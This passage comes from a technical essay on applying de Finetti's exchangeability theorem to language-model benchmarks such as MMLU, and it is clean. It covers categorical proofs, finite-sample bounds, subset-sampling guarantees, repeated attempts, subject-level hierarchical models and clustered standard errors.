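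It is also hard to tell from F what an evaluator is uncertain about. Suppose Ana is sure that the medical model scores 90% on recall and 50% on patient cases, but doesn't know whether the population is 70% recall or 20% recall. Ben is sure that it is 70% recall, but doesn't know whether the model scores 90% and 50% or only 70% and 30%. Both put half their weight on θ = 0.78 and half on θ = 0.58. They therefore have the same F and make the same forecast about every sequence of scores. If the scores settle at 58%, Ana will conclude that the population is mainly patient cases, on which the model succeeds half the time. Ben will conclude that the model scores only 70% on recall and 30% on patient cases. They would give very different advice to a hospital that wants to use the model on patient cases.

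F is easily confused with the spread of success probabilities across tasks, because both are distributions on the interval from 0 to 1. Miller's evenly spread success probabilities describe items of different difficulty, with θ = ½, while the uniform distribution of Bowyer and colleagues describes uncertainty about a single θ. The two are the same element of PP{0, 1}. But the probability that a model gets two different items right is ½ × ½ = 1/4 in Miller's example and ∫ θ² dθ = 1/3 in that of Bowyer and colleagues, because one right answer gives information about the next item only in the second case. An evaluator who plots the difficulties of a thousand items therefore learns their spread but does not obtain an F.

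### Observing the tasks as well

An evaluator normally has the prompts as well as the scores, and can apply the theorem to pairs (t, s) of a task and the score on it. If the sequence of pairs is infinitely exchangeable, each candidate directing measure q is a joint distribution over tasks and scores. It splits into a task distribution and a response rule. For countably many tasks,

Q(t) = q(t, 1) + q(t, 0) and f(t) = q(t, 1) / Q(t)

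This is the closest the theorem comes to a latent distribution over tasks. The mixing measure μ now represents a joint belief about Q and f, and Ana's μ differs from Ben's. Averaging the success probabilities within each q gives F, but μ can't be recovered from F.

The formula for f fails where Q(t) = 0. Fritz and colleagues, whose proof splits joint distributions in the same way, note that the conditional probability is arbitrary there. They call it unique only up to *almost sure* equality, meaning that two versions may differ on any set of tasks with total probability zero. If Q covers only exam questions, an f that is 0 on all clinical notes represents the sequence exactly as well as an f that is 1 on them. Even complete knowledge of q would not determine the model's performance on clinical notes.

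Recovering Q and f requires a stronger premise, that the pairs of tasks and scores are exchangeable. Exchangeable pairs imply exchangeable scores, since one can ignore the tasks, but the converse is false. Suppose a benchmark alternates between arithmetic and history, and an evaluator expects the model to be equally good at both. The scores may well be exchangeable for her, but the pairs are not, because she is certain the first task is arithmetic and the second is history, and would give the reverse order probability zero.

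To treat the pairs as exchangeable, the evaluator must judge that the order of the tasks themselves carries no information. But if she has already read the benchmark, she knows which task is in each position, so she gives that order probability one and any other order probability zero. She can try to recover the opinion she would have had before reading the list, but that opinion is about how people write and select test items and has little to do with the model. She needs such an opinion if she wants a latent Q, but not if she only calls the scores exchangeable.

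The table below shows the levels for the medical example, where T is the set of tasks. Ana is the evaluator in the rows for F and μ.

| Object | Where it belongs | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| One observation | T × {0, 1} | a recall question, answered correctly |
| Task distribution Q | PT | 70% recall, 30% cases |
| Response rule f | maps from T to P{0, 1} | 0.9 on recall, 0.5 on cases |
| Success rate θ | P{0, 1} | 0.78 |
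| Opinion F about θ | PP{0, 1} | half on 0.78, half on 0.58 |
| Directing measure q | P(T × {0, 1}) | recall right 63%, recall wrong 7%, case right 15%, case wrong 15% |
| Mixing measure μ | PP(T × {0, 1}) | half on this q, half on the q with 20% recall |

### One draw from the mixing measure

We can describe sampling from p as drawing q once from μ and then drawing every benchmark item from q. Adding items improves the evaluator's estimate of q, but not her knowledge of how μ spreads its weight, because the benchmark still contains only one draw from μ.

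Suppose μ puts half its weight on a success rate of 0.6 and half on 0.9, and a benchmark of 10,000 items gives a score of 90%. The score is strong evidence that the success rate for this benchmark is 0.9, but it is almost no evidence about whether the weights were 50–50 or 20–80, or whether 0.6 was possible at all. An evaluator can use 10,000 items to estimate one success rate confidently without learning how much success rates would vary from one such benchmark to another.

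Learning about that variation would require many benchmarks, each with its own q. An evaluator who regards the benchmarks as exchangeable could apply the theorem to them, with the distributions q as the observations. The directing measure would then be an element of PPX. It would describe how benchmarks actually vary, which she could learn about from data, and her uncertainty about it would be an element of PPPX. But she would have to judge that the order of the benchmarks doesn't matter, which is doubtful if later ones are written to be harder.

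The limitation remains on de Finetti's subjective reading of μ, but in a different form. The uniqueness of μ means that the evaluator's probabilities for all possible sequences determine μ, not that the one sequence she observes determines it.

### Versions in category theory

In the last few years, several mathematicians have proved de Finetti's theorem using *category theory*, which studies objects through the maps between them and how those maps combine. Here the objects are spaces of possible outcomes, and the maps are the probabilistic maps of the Giry monad.

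Jacobs and Staton (2020), in *De Finetti's Construction as a Categorical Limit*, treat the binary case with urns. For each number K, an evaluator states her probabilities for the contents of an urn that records K trials, with a black ball for every success and a white ball for every failure. Her opinions are consistent if removing a random ball from the urn for K + 1 trials gives the same probabilities as the urn for K trials. For example, an evaluator who thinks all totals equally likely is consistent. For two trials, she gives probability 1/3 to each of the urns with two, one and no black balls. After a random ball is removed, the remaining ball is black with probability 1/3 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/2, which matches her one-trial urn. A process that strictly alternates between failure and success, starting with failure, is inconsistent because its one-trial urn always holds a white ball, while removing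 a random ball from its two-trial urn leaves a black ball half the time.

Jacobs and Staton prove that every consistent family of opinions, one for each K, comes from exactly one distribution over success rates. In categorical terms, the interval from 0 to 1 is the *limit* of the chain of urns. Their proof uses Felix Hausdorff's theorem on which sequences are the moments of a distribution, so it is close to Kirsch's. They also show that any exchangeable process that generates successes and failures, such as Pólya's urn, has exactly one map into the process of tossing a coin of fixed bias. For Pólya's urn, the map sends the current contents to the matching beta distribution.

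Fritz, Gonda and Perrone prove de Finetti's theorem for more general observations. They work in a *Markov category*, an abstract setting in which one can run probabilistic maps in sequence or in parallel and copy or discard their outputs. They also assume that conditional probabilities exist, that each space X has a space PX of distributions on it, and that infinite sequences of observations form a space. Standard Borel spaces satisfy all three assumptions.

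Their argument starts from the fact that discarding some members of an exchangeable sequence leaves the distribution of the rest unchanged. They then forecast one observation by conditioning on all the others, and show that dropping the first of those others does not change the forecast. Repeating this step shows that the forecast depends only on the tail of the sequence. Given the forecast, the observations are independent, and each has the forecast as its distribution. The latent q is therefore the predictive distribution for one observation given infinitely many others. For a benchmark, this gives q a meaning without a hidden population of tasks, but the prediction requires infinitely many results, which nobody will have.

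The result also covers exchangeable processes that depend on a parameter, an extension that Fritz and colleagues believe was new. For example, the parameter could be the choice of language model. If the evaluator's probabilities are exchangeable for each model, then each model has its own μ, and μ varies with the model in a well-behaved way.

They could not show that μ is unique in every category that satisfies their assumptions. A year later, Moss and Perrone supplied the missing condition, that repeated draws determine a distribution over distributions. Hewitt and Savage had already shown uniqueness for ordinary probability, so the advance was placing that result within the abstract theory.

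Crubillé (2026), in *Interpreting De Finetti's Theorem in the Category of Integrable Cones*, proves that the urn and infinite-sequence formulations are equivalent under mild conditions. She uses this to extend the urn theorem from the binary case to all standard Borel spaces. Her main interest is programming languages. *Linear logic*, which tracks how often a program uses its data, has a construction for data that a program may use any number of times. Integrable cones are spaces that can represent both this construction and ordinary probabilistic maps. Crubillé shows that exchangeable sequences of values from a countable set can be represented within the construction. An i.i.d. sequence corresponds to a value that returns a fresh independent sample at each use.

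Another recent proof uses long-run frequencies explicitly. *Empirical Measures and Strong Laws of Large Numbers in Categorical Probability* (Fritz, Gonda and colleagues, 2025) derives both de Finetti's theorem and the strong law of large numbers from the properties of a map that takes an infinite sequence and returns a random draw from its long-run frequencies. The map is undefined for some sequences because they have no long-run frequencies. For example, if failures and successes come in alternating blocks, each twice as long as the one before, the share of successes never settles. Benchmark scores could behave this way if someone kept adding ever longer blocks of easy and hard items. An evaluator who judges the scores exchangeable must give such sequences probability zero, but they could still occur if that judgement is wrong.

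*The Aldous–Hoover Theorem in Categorical Probability* (2024) extends the approach to exchangeable arrays, and *Involutive Markov categories and the quantum de Finetti theorem* (2023) extends it to quantum probability.

### What the formalism contributes to evaluation

For an evaluator, the Giry monad is mostly useful for bookkeeping. Requiring every quantity to belong to a definite space exposes some mistakes immediately. For example, someone who applies de Finetti's theorem to a list of scores and calls the result a latent distribution over tasks has confused PP{0, 1} with PT, and no operation of the Giry monad turns one into the other. Checking the spaces also shows where information is lost, since chaining always ends with an average. It does not catch every error, because the spread of item difficulties and the evaluator's uncertainty about θ belong to the same space and differ only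 in interpretation.

Evaluators can understand much of this without category theory. The main point is that θ = ∫ f dQ, and that many pairs of Q and f give the same θ. The categorical proofs offer evaluators little that is new, but this is not a flaw, since they were not written for that purpose.

They also give no reason to believe that a particular sequence of test items is exchangeable, which every version assumes. For infinite sequences, the theorem is an "if and only if", so its conclusion is equivalent to that assumption. Exchangeability may be easier to think about, since it concerns only the order of observable things. But a critic who doubts that benchmark items behave like draws from any distribution has the same grounds for doubting that they are exchangeable, so the theorem doesn't answer her doubt.

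## Finite benchmarks and the infinite sequence the theorem needs

De Finetti's theorem concerns infinite sequences, but every benchmark is finite. The difference matters because a finite sequence can be exchangeable without being a mixture of independent draws.

Kerns and Székely (2006), in *Definetti's Theorem for Abstract Finite Exchangeable Sequences*, credit the standard counterexample to the statistician Persi Diaconis. An urn holds two balls, one marked 1 for success and one marked 0 for failure, and someone draws both without putting the first one back. The result is "1, 0" or "0, 1", each with probability ½, so the draws are exchangeable. Now suppose some distribution F over success rates reproduced these probabilities. Two successes never occur, so

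∫ θ² dF(θ) = 0

which requires F to put all its weight on θ = 0. Two failures never occur either, so ∫ (1 − θ)² dF(θ) = 0, which requires F to put all its weight on θ = 1. No F can do both.

An evaluator is in the same position if a colleague tells her that a model got exactly one of two items right, without telling her which. If she then learns that the first answer was right, she knows that the second was wrong. A mixture of independent draws never behaves like this. Given θ, the probability that both answers are right is θ², so for someone who doesn't know θ the covariance of the two scores is

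Cov(X₁, X₂) = E[θ²] − (E[θ])² = Var(θ)

and a variance cannot be negative. The answers have nothing in common except the unknown θ, and a right answer can only be evidence that θ is high. In the two-ball urn, the covariance is 0 − ¼ = −¼. Drawing without replacement from an urn of N balls gives every pair of draws a correlation of −1/(N − 1), because each success leaves one success fewer. With 100 balls that is only about −0.01, but it is still enough to rule out an exact mixture.

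Kerns and Székely prove that de Finetti's formula holds for every finite exchangeable list if F may have negative weights. For the two-ball urn, F can put weight −½ on θ = 0, 2 on θ = ½ and −½ on θ = 1. The probability of "1, 0" is then 2 × ¼ = ½, and that of "1, 1" is 2 × ¼ − ½ = 0, as required. The formula holds algebraically, but this F isn't a latent distribution, because an evaluator can't assign probability −½ to a model always failing, and nobody can draw a θ from F.

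### Shuffled lists

Shuffling a finite list at random makes it exchangeable. Suppose someone collects 100 questions by any method and puts them in random order. If the model answers each question with no memory of the others, its scores are exchangeable, even if the person kept only questions that the model had already failed.

Computer scientists use the same device to study algorithms that learn from a stream of data. *Online Learning in the Random Order Model* (Bernasconi, Celli and colleagues, 2025) examines a setting in which an adversary writes the whole list of losses in advance and a uniform shuffle decides their order. The shuffle makes the stream exchangeable, even though the adversary chose every loss in it.

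A shuffled list also differs from independent draws because it never repeats an entry, and an algorithm can detect this. Bernasconi and colleagues describe an algorithm that keeps playing the same action until a loss repeats, then switches to a sensible strategy. Independent draws from T equally likely losses produce a repeat after about 1.25√T draws on average, so the algorithm soon switches. In a shuffled list of T different losses, it keeps playing a bad action to the end. Independent draws from MMLU's 14,042 questions would repeat an entry after about 150 draws on average, but a shuffled copy never would.

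Shuffling 100 questions makes those 100 exchangeable, but it provides no evidence about questions outside the list. A question that someone writes next month had no chance of landing in any of the first 100 positions, so the shuffle doesn't make the list of 101 exchangeable. An evaluator may still judge all 101 exchangeable, but her reasons would have to concern how people wrote and chose the questions.

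### Extending the list

To draw conclusions about further items, an evaluator needs her list to be *extendible*, meaning that it could be the start of a longer exchangeable list. Konstantopoulos and Yuan (2015), in *On the extendibility of finitely exchangeable probability measures*, give a necessary and sufficient condition for extending a list of n observations to one of N, and also treat extension to an infinite sequence.

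Suppose an evaluator thinks two answers will differ, one right and one wrong, with probability 0.6, and assigns 0.2 each to "both right" and "both wrong". These probabilities can be extended to six exchangeable items, because two draws without replacement from an urn with three successes and three failures differ with probability 2 × 3/6 × 3/5 = 0.6. They can't be extended to seven, because even the most evenly divided urn with seven balls gives only 2 × 3/7 × 4/6, or about 0.57. For an infinite sequence the maximum is 0.5, the value for a fair coin.

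Kerns and Székely explain that the variance of a sum of N exchangeable scores can't be negative, so the correlation between any two of them must be at least −1/(N − 1). The evaluator's two answers have a correlation of −0.2, so her list can contain at most six scores.

De Finetti's formula is approximately right if a list can be extended far but not forever. In *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (1980), Diaconis and David Freedman bounded the error. As in the proof by counts, the first k members of an exchangeable list of n behave like draws without replacement from an urn of n balls. Putting each ball back after drawing it would give a mixture of independent draws, so the error is no larger than the difference between the two ways of drawing.

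Diaconis and Freedman measure that difference by *total variation distance*, which they define as twice the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Their bounds are 2ck/n when each observation has c possible values, and k(k − 1)/n when the number of values is unlimited. *Generalized Symmetric Polynomials and an Approximate De Finetti Representation* (Bobkov, 2005) defines the distance as the gap itself, which lies between 0 and 1. Under that definition, Diaconis and Freedman's bounds become ck/n and k(k − 1)/(2n). The factor of two is easy to lose. *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy* (Gavalakis, Johnson and Kontoyiannis, 2024) includes it in the definition of the distance but omits it from the second bound.

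MMLU has n = 14,042 questions, and each is scored right or wrong, so c = 2 and the first bound is 2k/14,042. For 100 questions from a shuffled MMLU, the bound is 0.014. The probability of an event such as "at least 80 of the 100 are right" is therefore within 1.4 percentage points of what it would be under independent draws. For 5,000 questions the bound is 0.71, which is almost no restriction.

A newer result that Gavalakis and colleagues review is much sharper. It bounds the *relative entropy*, another measure of how far apart two distributions are, by

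(c − 1)k(k − 1) / (2(n − 1)(n − k + 1))

and the square root of half this number bounds the gap in probability. That gives about 0.004 for 100 questions and 0.22 for 5,000.

These figures are for scores alone. An evaluator who wants a latent distribution over tasks has to use pairs of tasks and scores, and then c is at least as large as the number of tasks. The best general bound, which Bobkov also states, is

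1 − n! / (nᵏ(n − k)!)

This is the probability that k independent draws from n different tasks include a repeat. No mixture of independent draws approximates a shuffled list of different tasks more closely than this.

| Largest gap in probability | 100 of 14,042 | 5,000 of 14,042 |
|---|---|---|
| Scores, bound from 1980 | 0.014 | 0.71 |
| Scores, relative-entropy bound | 0.004 | 0.22 |
| Tasks paired with scores | 0.30 | 1.00 |

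Even where the approximation is good, its latent distribution covers only the items in the longer list, because the proofs use the make-up of that list as the directing measure. If the longer list is MMLU in shuffled order, the evaluator approximates her sample with independent draws from a distribution that gives each of the 14,042 questions the same probability and every other question zero probability.

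The theorem's requirement of an infinite sequence is a smaller problem than it seems, because the bounds show that a long finite sequence gives approximately the same result. Suppose an evaluator regards her 100-item benchmark as the start of an exchangeable list of 1,000. By the relative-entropy bound, her probabilities for the 100 scores are then within about 0.05 of a mixture, or within 0.005 if the list has 10,000 items. But she still has to judge that the 900 or 9,900 items she hasn't seen would be exchangeable with the 100 she has.

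### Why one run can't settle the matter

If a model gets 80 of 100 items right, as in the earlier example, the scores fit two explanations that differ on whether the sequence can be extended. Each answer may have been an independent draw with θ = 0.8, in which case the sequence can be extended forever and remain exchangeable. Or the scores may have been drawn without replacement from an urn with exactly 80 successes and 20 failures, in which case an exchangeable sequence can't be extended even to item 101.

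If anything, the scores fit the urn better. The urn guarantees a total of 80, whereas independent draws with θ = 0.8 produce exactly 80 successes only about 10% of the time, so the observed pattern is about ten times as probable under the urn. This is a poor reason to believe in the urn, since someone who sees a different total can always propose a different urn to match it. An evaluator who prefers independent draws is relying on something other than the scores.

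She can't check the correlation between positions either. Any two scores drawn from the urn have a correlation of −1/99, but she would need many lists to estimate the correlation between the scores in positions 3 and 7, and she has only one. Rerunning the benchmark would only tell her more about the same 100 items.

Lin, Frei and de la Peña (2026) study MMLU in *Bounded Difference Concentration for Infinitely Exchangeable Sequences* and call infinite exchangeability a modelling assumption that one finite benchmark run can't prove. They check MMLU's subjects for strongly negative dependence, which would count against the assumption, but point out that positive dependence doesn't establish it.

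### From a subset to the full benchmark

One inference from benchmark scores needs no extension at all. Suppose an evaluator wants a model's score on all of MMLU but can only afford to run part of it. She picks k of the n questions at random and uses the score on them as an estimate. Lin and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − α, the two scores differ by no more than

√( (n − k)/(2kn) × ln(2/α) )

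For k = 5,000, n = 14,042 and α = 0.05, this is 0.0154. A random sample of 36% of the questions therefore estimates the full score to within 1.54 percentage points at 95% confidence, whatever the model's accuracy.

Their proof starts from de Finetti's theorem, but the uncertainty about θ cancels when the subset score is compared with the full score, because θ shifts both by the same amount. Suppose the evaluator gives equal weight to θ = 0.6 and θ = 0.9. Her expected score for the full benchmark is 75%, and the actual score will be about 15 points away from that no matter how many questions there are. But the subset score will be close to the full score, whether that is near 60% or near 90%.

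The difference between the two averages is a weighted sum of all n scores. Each question in the subset has weight 1/k − 1/n, and each of the others has weight −1/n. These weights add up to zero and, given θ, every score has expected value θ, so the expected difference is also zero. Any actual difference comes from which questions happen to fall into the subset, and there is none when k = n.

θ cancels, and the evaluator never needed it. Lin and colleagues cite Robert Serfling's 1974 inequality, which applies to random draws without replacement from any fixed list of bounded numbers. For 5,000 of 14,042 questions, it also gives 1.54 points. Lee and Kim (2026), in *A Sharper Hoeffding Bound for Weighted Sums of Exchangeable Random Variables*, prove a bound like that of Lin and colleagues for every finite exchangeable list, extendible or not. Dropping the assumption of an endless sequence multiplies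 the squared width by about 1 + 3/(2n), which for MMLU is an increase of roughly 0.01%.

The guarantee is conservative in practice. Lin and colleagues ran six small open-weight Gemma and Qwen models on all of MMLU and calculated how much scores on random subsets differed from the full score.

| Questions in the subset | Guaranteed margin (95%) | Actual margin, worst of six models |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 8.51 points | 6.17 points |
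| 1,000 | 4.14 points | 2.99 points |
| 5,000 | 1.54 points | 1.11 points |
| 10,000 | 0.73 points | 0.52 points |

The same reasoning applies to the gap between two models' scores on the same questions. The difference on one question can be −1, 0 or 1, which is twice the range of a single score, so the guaranteed margin for 5,000 questions doubles to about 3.1 points.

All this depends on choosing the questions at random. An evaluator who takes the first 5,000 from a file sorted by subject has no such guarantee. The evaluator can justify this inference simply by shuffling the file first.

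### From the benchmark to new items

An evaluator who wants to go beyond the list can often run the model several times on each item. It is reasonable to idealise these attempts as an infinite sequence, because she can repeat the same prompt for as long as she can pay for it. If each request starts afresh, the order of the attempts doesn't matter. De Finetti's theorem then lets her treat the attempts on each item t as independent flips of a coin with an unknown bias, which is the response rule's success probability f(t).

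Ye shows that with r such attempts at each item, the expected counts determine only the first r moments of the distribution of success probabilities across the items. One attempt per item gives the average and two also give the variance, but it takes four to distinguish a uniform distribution from an equal mix of success probabilities 0.211 and 0.789.

Some popular questions about language models, such as what share of problems a model can ever solve, can be only partly answered with a finite number of attempts. Every problem the model has solved counts toward that share, so the data give a lower bound. But a problem it has failed 128 times may still be solvable. If its probability of success on each attempt is 0.001, the model has an 88% chance of failing 128 times in a row, but a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. For the same reason, Ye reports only lower bounds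 for the chance of at least one success in k attempts when k is much larger than the number of attempts made.

More attempts at each problem also don't reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of problems. Suppose a model always solves 50 of 100 problems and always fails the other 50. It scores 50% on every run, so the fixed-benchmark score has no error, but Miller's standard error for the population score is still 5 percentage points.

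Ye's simulations show the same effect in less extreme cases. They use 1,000 problems and estimate a smoothed version of the share of them that the model can ever solve. As attempts per problem rise from 32 to 512, the median width of Ye's interval for the fixed problems falls from 14.9 to 3.2 points. An analyst who knew all 1,000 success probabilities exactly would still need an interval 5.7 points wide for the population.

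Evaluators who repeat each problem might pool all the runs, treating 99 problems with five attempts each as 495 separate problems. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the effect of pooling on programming tests. They ran 16 models on 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a website of automatically judged programming exercises, with five attempts per problem under each of two prompts. Their main comparison uses the 14 models with consistent settings. The uncertainty interval from the pooled runs was too narrow by a median factor of 2.05 for performance on new problems, and too wide by a median factor of 1.96 for performance on the same 99 problems.

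Both errors follow from Miller's decomposition. With r attempts at each of n problems, only its second term, the noise in answering, shrinks with r:

(Var(x) + E[σ²]/r) / n

Pooling divides both terms by r. For the fixed problems, the first term should be absent because any rerun would use the same problems, but pooling keeps part of it.

Let ρ be the share of the total variance that lies between problems. The pooled interval is too narrow for new problems by a factor of √(1 + (r − 1)ρ) and too wide for the fixed ones by a factor of 1/√(1 − ρ). Zhou and colleagues found a median ρ of 0.744, which makes both factors about 2 when r = 5. At a pass rate of 80%, the pooled interval would be about ±3.5 points, but the correct interval would be about ±1.8 for the fixed problems and ±7.0 for new ones.

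The two factors happen to be this close because each problem was attempted five times. With 50 attempts per problem and the same ρ, the pooled interval would still be about twice too wide for the fixed problems, but it would be six times too narrow for new ones. This is because the extra attempts make the pooled results look more precise without adding any problems.

Repeated attempts at the same problems don't help much when the analysis is correct either. On average across the models, 79.7% of problems had the same outcome on all five attempts, so repetition had little noise to average out. Zhou and colleagues estimate that, compared with a single attempt, unlimited repetition could narrow the interval for new problems by 14% for the median model and by 23% for the model with the most to gain. With intervals that account for the grouping of runs by problem, 12 of the 15 gaps between neighbours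 in their ranking were too small to resolve. These figures come from one benchmark at a fairly low sampling temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary. At higher temperatures, repetition could help more.

The wider interval still depends on the assumption that new problems will be of the same kind as the old ones. Zhou and colleagues took the 100 most recent public problems that didn't require a subscription, and dropped one because some responses were missing. They point out that these problems are a complete record of one period, not a random draw, and they call it an idealisation to treat them as a sample from a population. The interval of ±7 points accounts for the luck of getting these 99 problems instead of another 99 of the same kind, but not for the possibility that LeetCode's next hundred problems will be harder.

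## Related items, subject groups and tables of models by items

The 99 LeetCode problems are at least all of one kind, but MMLU's questions come from 57 subjects. An evaluator who can see the subject names is unlikely to treat a question about abstract algebra as interchangeable with one about law. She may still think that the order of the questions within abstract algebra carries no information. De Finetti extended his theorem to cover this weaker judgement.

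Scores are *partially exchangeable* if they are exchangeable within stated groups but not across them. If the groups are subjects, reshuffling the algebra questions leaves the evaluator's probabilities unchanged, but swapping an algebra question with a law question may change them. *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024) repeats de Finetti's example of two coins. Someone who finds the coins exactly alike may judge all their tosses exchangeable. If the coins are completely different, she will treat their tosses as two unrelated sequences. If they are almost alike, tosses of one coin will still affect her opinion of the other, though less directly.

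For M groups of right-or-wrong scores, with s_j right answers out of n_j in group j, the extended theorem gives a pattern of scores the probability

∫ θ₁^s₁ (1 − θ₁)^(n₁−s₁) × … × θ_M^s_M (1 − θ_M)^(n_M−s_M) dπ(θ₁, …, θ_M)

Each group has its own success rate, and π is a joint distribution over these rates. If two coins are identical, π puts all its weight on θ₁ = θ₂, and if they are unrelated, θ₁ and θ₂ are independent under π.

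Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 algebra questions right and has not seen a law question. An evaluator starts with a uniform distribution for each subject's success rate. If she thinks the two rates are equal, she gives the first law answer a 79.4% chance of being right. If she thinks they are unrelated, she gives it 50%, and if she weights the two opinions equally, 64.7%. She can't learn which opinion is correct from more algebra questions, because both lead to the same predictions about algebra.

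She may also think that the subjects' names give no clue to which ones the model will do better on. The success rates θ₁, …, θ_M are then exchangeable too. If she can imagine the list of subjects going on forever, de Finetti's theorem applies a second time, as it would to a list of exchangeable benchmarks, and the success rates behave as independent draws from an unknown distribution. Statisticians call this layered structure a *hierarchical model*.

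Treating subjects as exchangeable is a further assumption, and it can fail. *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* gives the example of clinical trials in several hospitals. If all the hospitals use the same treatment, their names carry no information, but if they use different doses, hospitals with similar doses should have similar results. MMLU has high-school and college versions of several subjects, so an evaluator who reads the subject names has a similar reason to expect some success rates to be closer together than others.

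Adding a third layer can partly address this. MMLU's subjects belong to four domains (STEM, humanities, social science and other), and an evaluator can treat subjects as exchangeable only within a domain. *A hierarchical version of the de Finetti and Aldous-Hoover representations* (2013) proves the corresponding theorem for any number of nested layers. Each score is then a function of independent random numbers, one each for the benchmark, the domain, the subject and the item. The theorem assumes an infinite supply at every layer, which is hard to justify for domains when there are only four.

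### Sampling noise and variation between success rates

Lin and colleagues split the error of a score into two parts. For an average over n items, the split is

score − E[θ] = (score − θ) + (θ − E[θ])

The difference between the score and θ is sampling noise, which shrinks as n grows. The difference between θ and its expected value comes from the mixing measure, and no number of items reduces it. Lin and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 95%, the score is within

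√( 2 × (1/(4n) + σ²) × ln 40 )

of E[θ]. Here σ² is a bound on the spread of θ that must be at least as large as its variance. They illustrate the result with 2,000 items and a θ drawn from the beta distribution that corresponds to 50 red and 50 black balls, for which σ² is exactly the variance. The margin is then 13.9 points. Anyone who left out σ² would get 3.0 points.

But 3.0 points is the correct margin for a different question. Gottschling and Caprio (2026), in *Hoeffding-Type Concentration Bounds for Exchangeable Random Variables*, study the limit L that the running average of an infinitely exchangeable sequence approaches. For right-or-wrong scores, L is θ. They prove that

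P(|score − L| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²)

whatever the mixing measure. This is Hoeffding's classical inequality for independent observations, except that the centre is random. With 2,000 items, the score is within 3.0 points of L with probability at least 95%.

The evaluator therefore does not need to allow for the spread of θ when further items come from the same directing measure, because they share the θ already measured from the first 2,000 scores. If the items come from a fresh draw of the directing measure, the evaluator does need to allow for that spread, because their θ could be any value the mixing measure permits.

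Gottschling and Caprio also bound the score by the smallest and largest values that L can take. They point out that this bound alone doesn't give a usable confidence interval, because an evaluator generally doesn't know those values. For a device that either always succeeds or always fails, the values are 0 and 1, so the bound rules out no possible score. The bound around L itself avoids this problem because its width depends only on n.

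In a benchmark with subjects, each subject has its own directing measure, so a new subject is a fresh draw. Suppose an evaluator knows that a model's success rates across subjects follow a beta distribution with a mean of 75% and a standard deviation of 15 points. She has tested it on ten subjects with 100 questions each, and in one of them, chemistry, it got 75 right. The typical error of her forecast depends heavily on what she wants to predict:

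| Next test | Standard deviation of the score |
|---|---|
| 100 more chemistry questions | 6.0 points |
| 100 more questions in each of the ten tested subjects | 1.8 points |
| 100 questions in one new subject | 15.5 points |
| 10,000 questions in one new subject | 15.0 points |
| 100 questions in each of ten new subjects | 4.9 points |

A longer test hardly matters for the new subject, because nearly all the uncertainty is about the subject's own success rate. According to *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, de Finetti made the general point that when there are endlessly many types of trial, a prediction typically concerns a new type, and all information about it is indirect. More questions on the ten old subjects would not help either. In practice the evaluator would also have to estimate the mean and spread from ten subjects, which would make forecasts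 for new subjects even less certain.

### MMLU's 57 subjects

To apply this reasoning to real data, Lin and colleagues gave all 14,042 questions to the six small Gemma and Qwen models they had used for the subset bound. They included five worked examples in each prompt and took the most probable of the four option letters as the answer. They analyse the average of the 57 subject accuracies, so every subject counts equally however many questions it has.

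Accuracy varies widely between subjects. Gemma 2 9B got 39.0% right in its worst subject and 95.3% in its best. For each of the six models, the standard deviation of accuracy across subjects was between 9.7 and 16.9 points. Sampling noise explains little of this variation, because it is at most 3.2 points for a subject of average size, about 246 questions.

To check that the differences are stable, Lin and colleagues randomly split each subject's questions into two halves and computed each model's accuracy on each half. They then correlated the two accuracies across the subjects in a domain, and repeated this 500 times. The mean correlations ranged from 0.66, for the smallest model on STEM, to 0.95, for Gemma 3 4B on the humanities, so subjects that are easy for a model in one half are mostly easy for it in the other.

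This is good evidence that subjects have success rates of their own, but weak evidence of exchangeability. The halves are random, so the calculation ignores the order of the questions. A subject would pass whether its questions ran from very easy to very hard or were thoroughly mixed.

To calculate the margins, they fitted a beta distribution to the subject success rates in each domain and added the resulting spread to the sampling noise. The table compares their 95% margins with those from the formula for independent items.

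| Model | Average over subjects | Worst and best subject | Margin, independent items | Margin, layered model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 46.5% | 24.6%, 64.6% | 0.82 points | 3.29 points |
| Gemma 2 2B | 54.6% | 22.1%, 81.2% | 0.83 points | 4.79 points |
| Gemma 3 4B | 59.5% | 26.5%, 87.2% | 0.82 points | 5.20 points |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 60.3% | 33.6%, 82.9% | 0.82 points | 4.01 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 72.5% | 39.0%, 95.3% | 0.75 points | 5.26 points |
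| Qwen3 8B | 76.4% | 45.0%, 93.8% | 0.72 points | 4.70 points |

The layered margins are four to seven times as wide as those for independent items, partly because the two are calculated differently. The layered margins come from an inequality that requires 2.72 standard deviations for 95% confidence, whereas the formula for independent items uses the bell curve's 1.96. With 1.96 in both columns, the layered margins would run from 2.4 to 3.8 points, still about three to five times as wide as the others.

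The wider margin applies to the model's average score over other subjects like these. For new questions in the same 57 subjects, the margin is about 0.8 points. The score on MMLU's own questions needs no margin, since these models' answers involved no random sampling and a rerun would give the same score. The term "population score" is therefore ambiguous for a benchmark with subjects, because the population may contain only new questions in the same subjects or new subjects too.

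The layered margins are less certain than they look, for several reasons. Lin and colleagues treat the four domains as fixed, since four are too few to estimate how domains vary. The model would need another term for a general academic ability that raised or lowered all four together. They also treat the fitted beta distributions as exact, although each depends on a limited number of subjects. MMLU also contains labelling errors. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the domains are coarse, giving the example of college biology and college mathematics, which both count as STEM but require different skills. Finally, MMLU's designers chose the 57 subjects rather than drawing them from a list, so the population of subjects is as hypothetical as the population of questions.

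Checking whether two models' margins in the table overlap is a mistaken way to compare them, because both models are tested on the same subjects. If a new set of subjects were hard, both scores would probably fall, so some of the variation between subjects cancels out of the difference between their scores. Not all of it does. Neuhof and Benjamini, in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, found that the ranking of models varies substantially from one MMLU subject to another.

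### Clustered standard errors

Miller deals with related items without fitting a distribution to the groups. He considers benchmarks whose questions come in *clusters*, such as several questions about one passage, and assumes that the clusters are independent draws. The standard error is then

√( SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄) )

where SE is the usual standard error and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different questions in the same cluster. Two questions on the same side of the average add to the sum, and two on opposite sides subtract from it.

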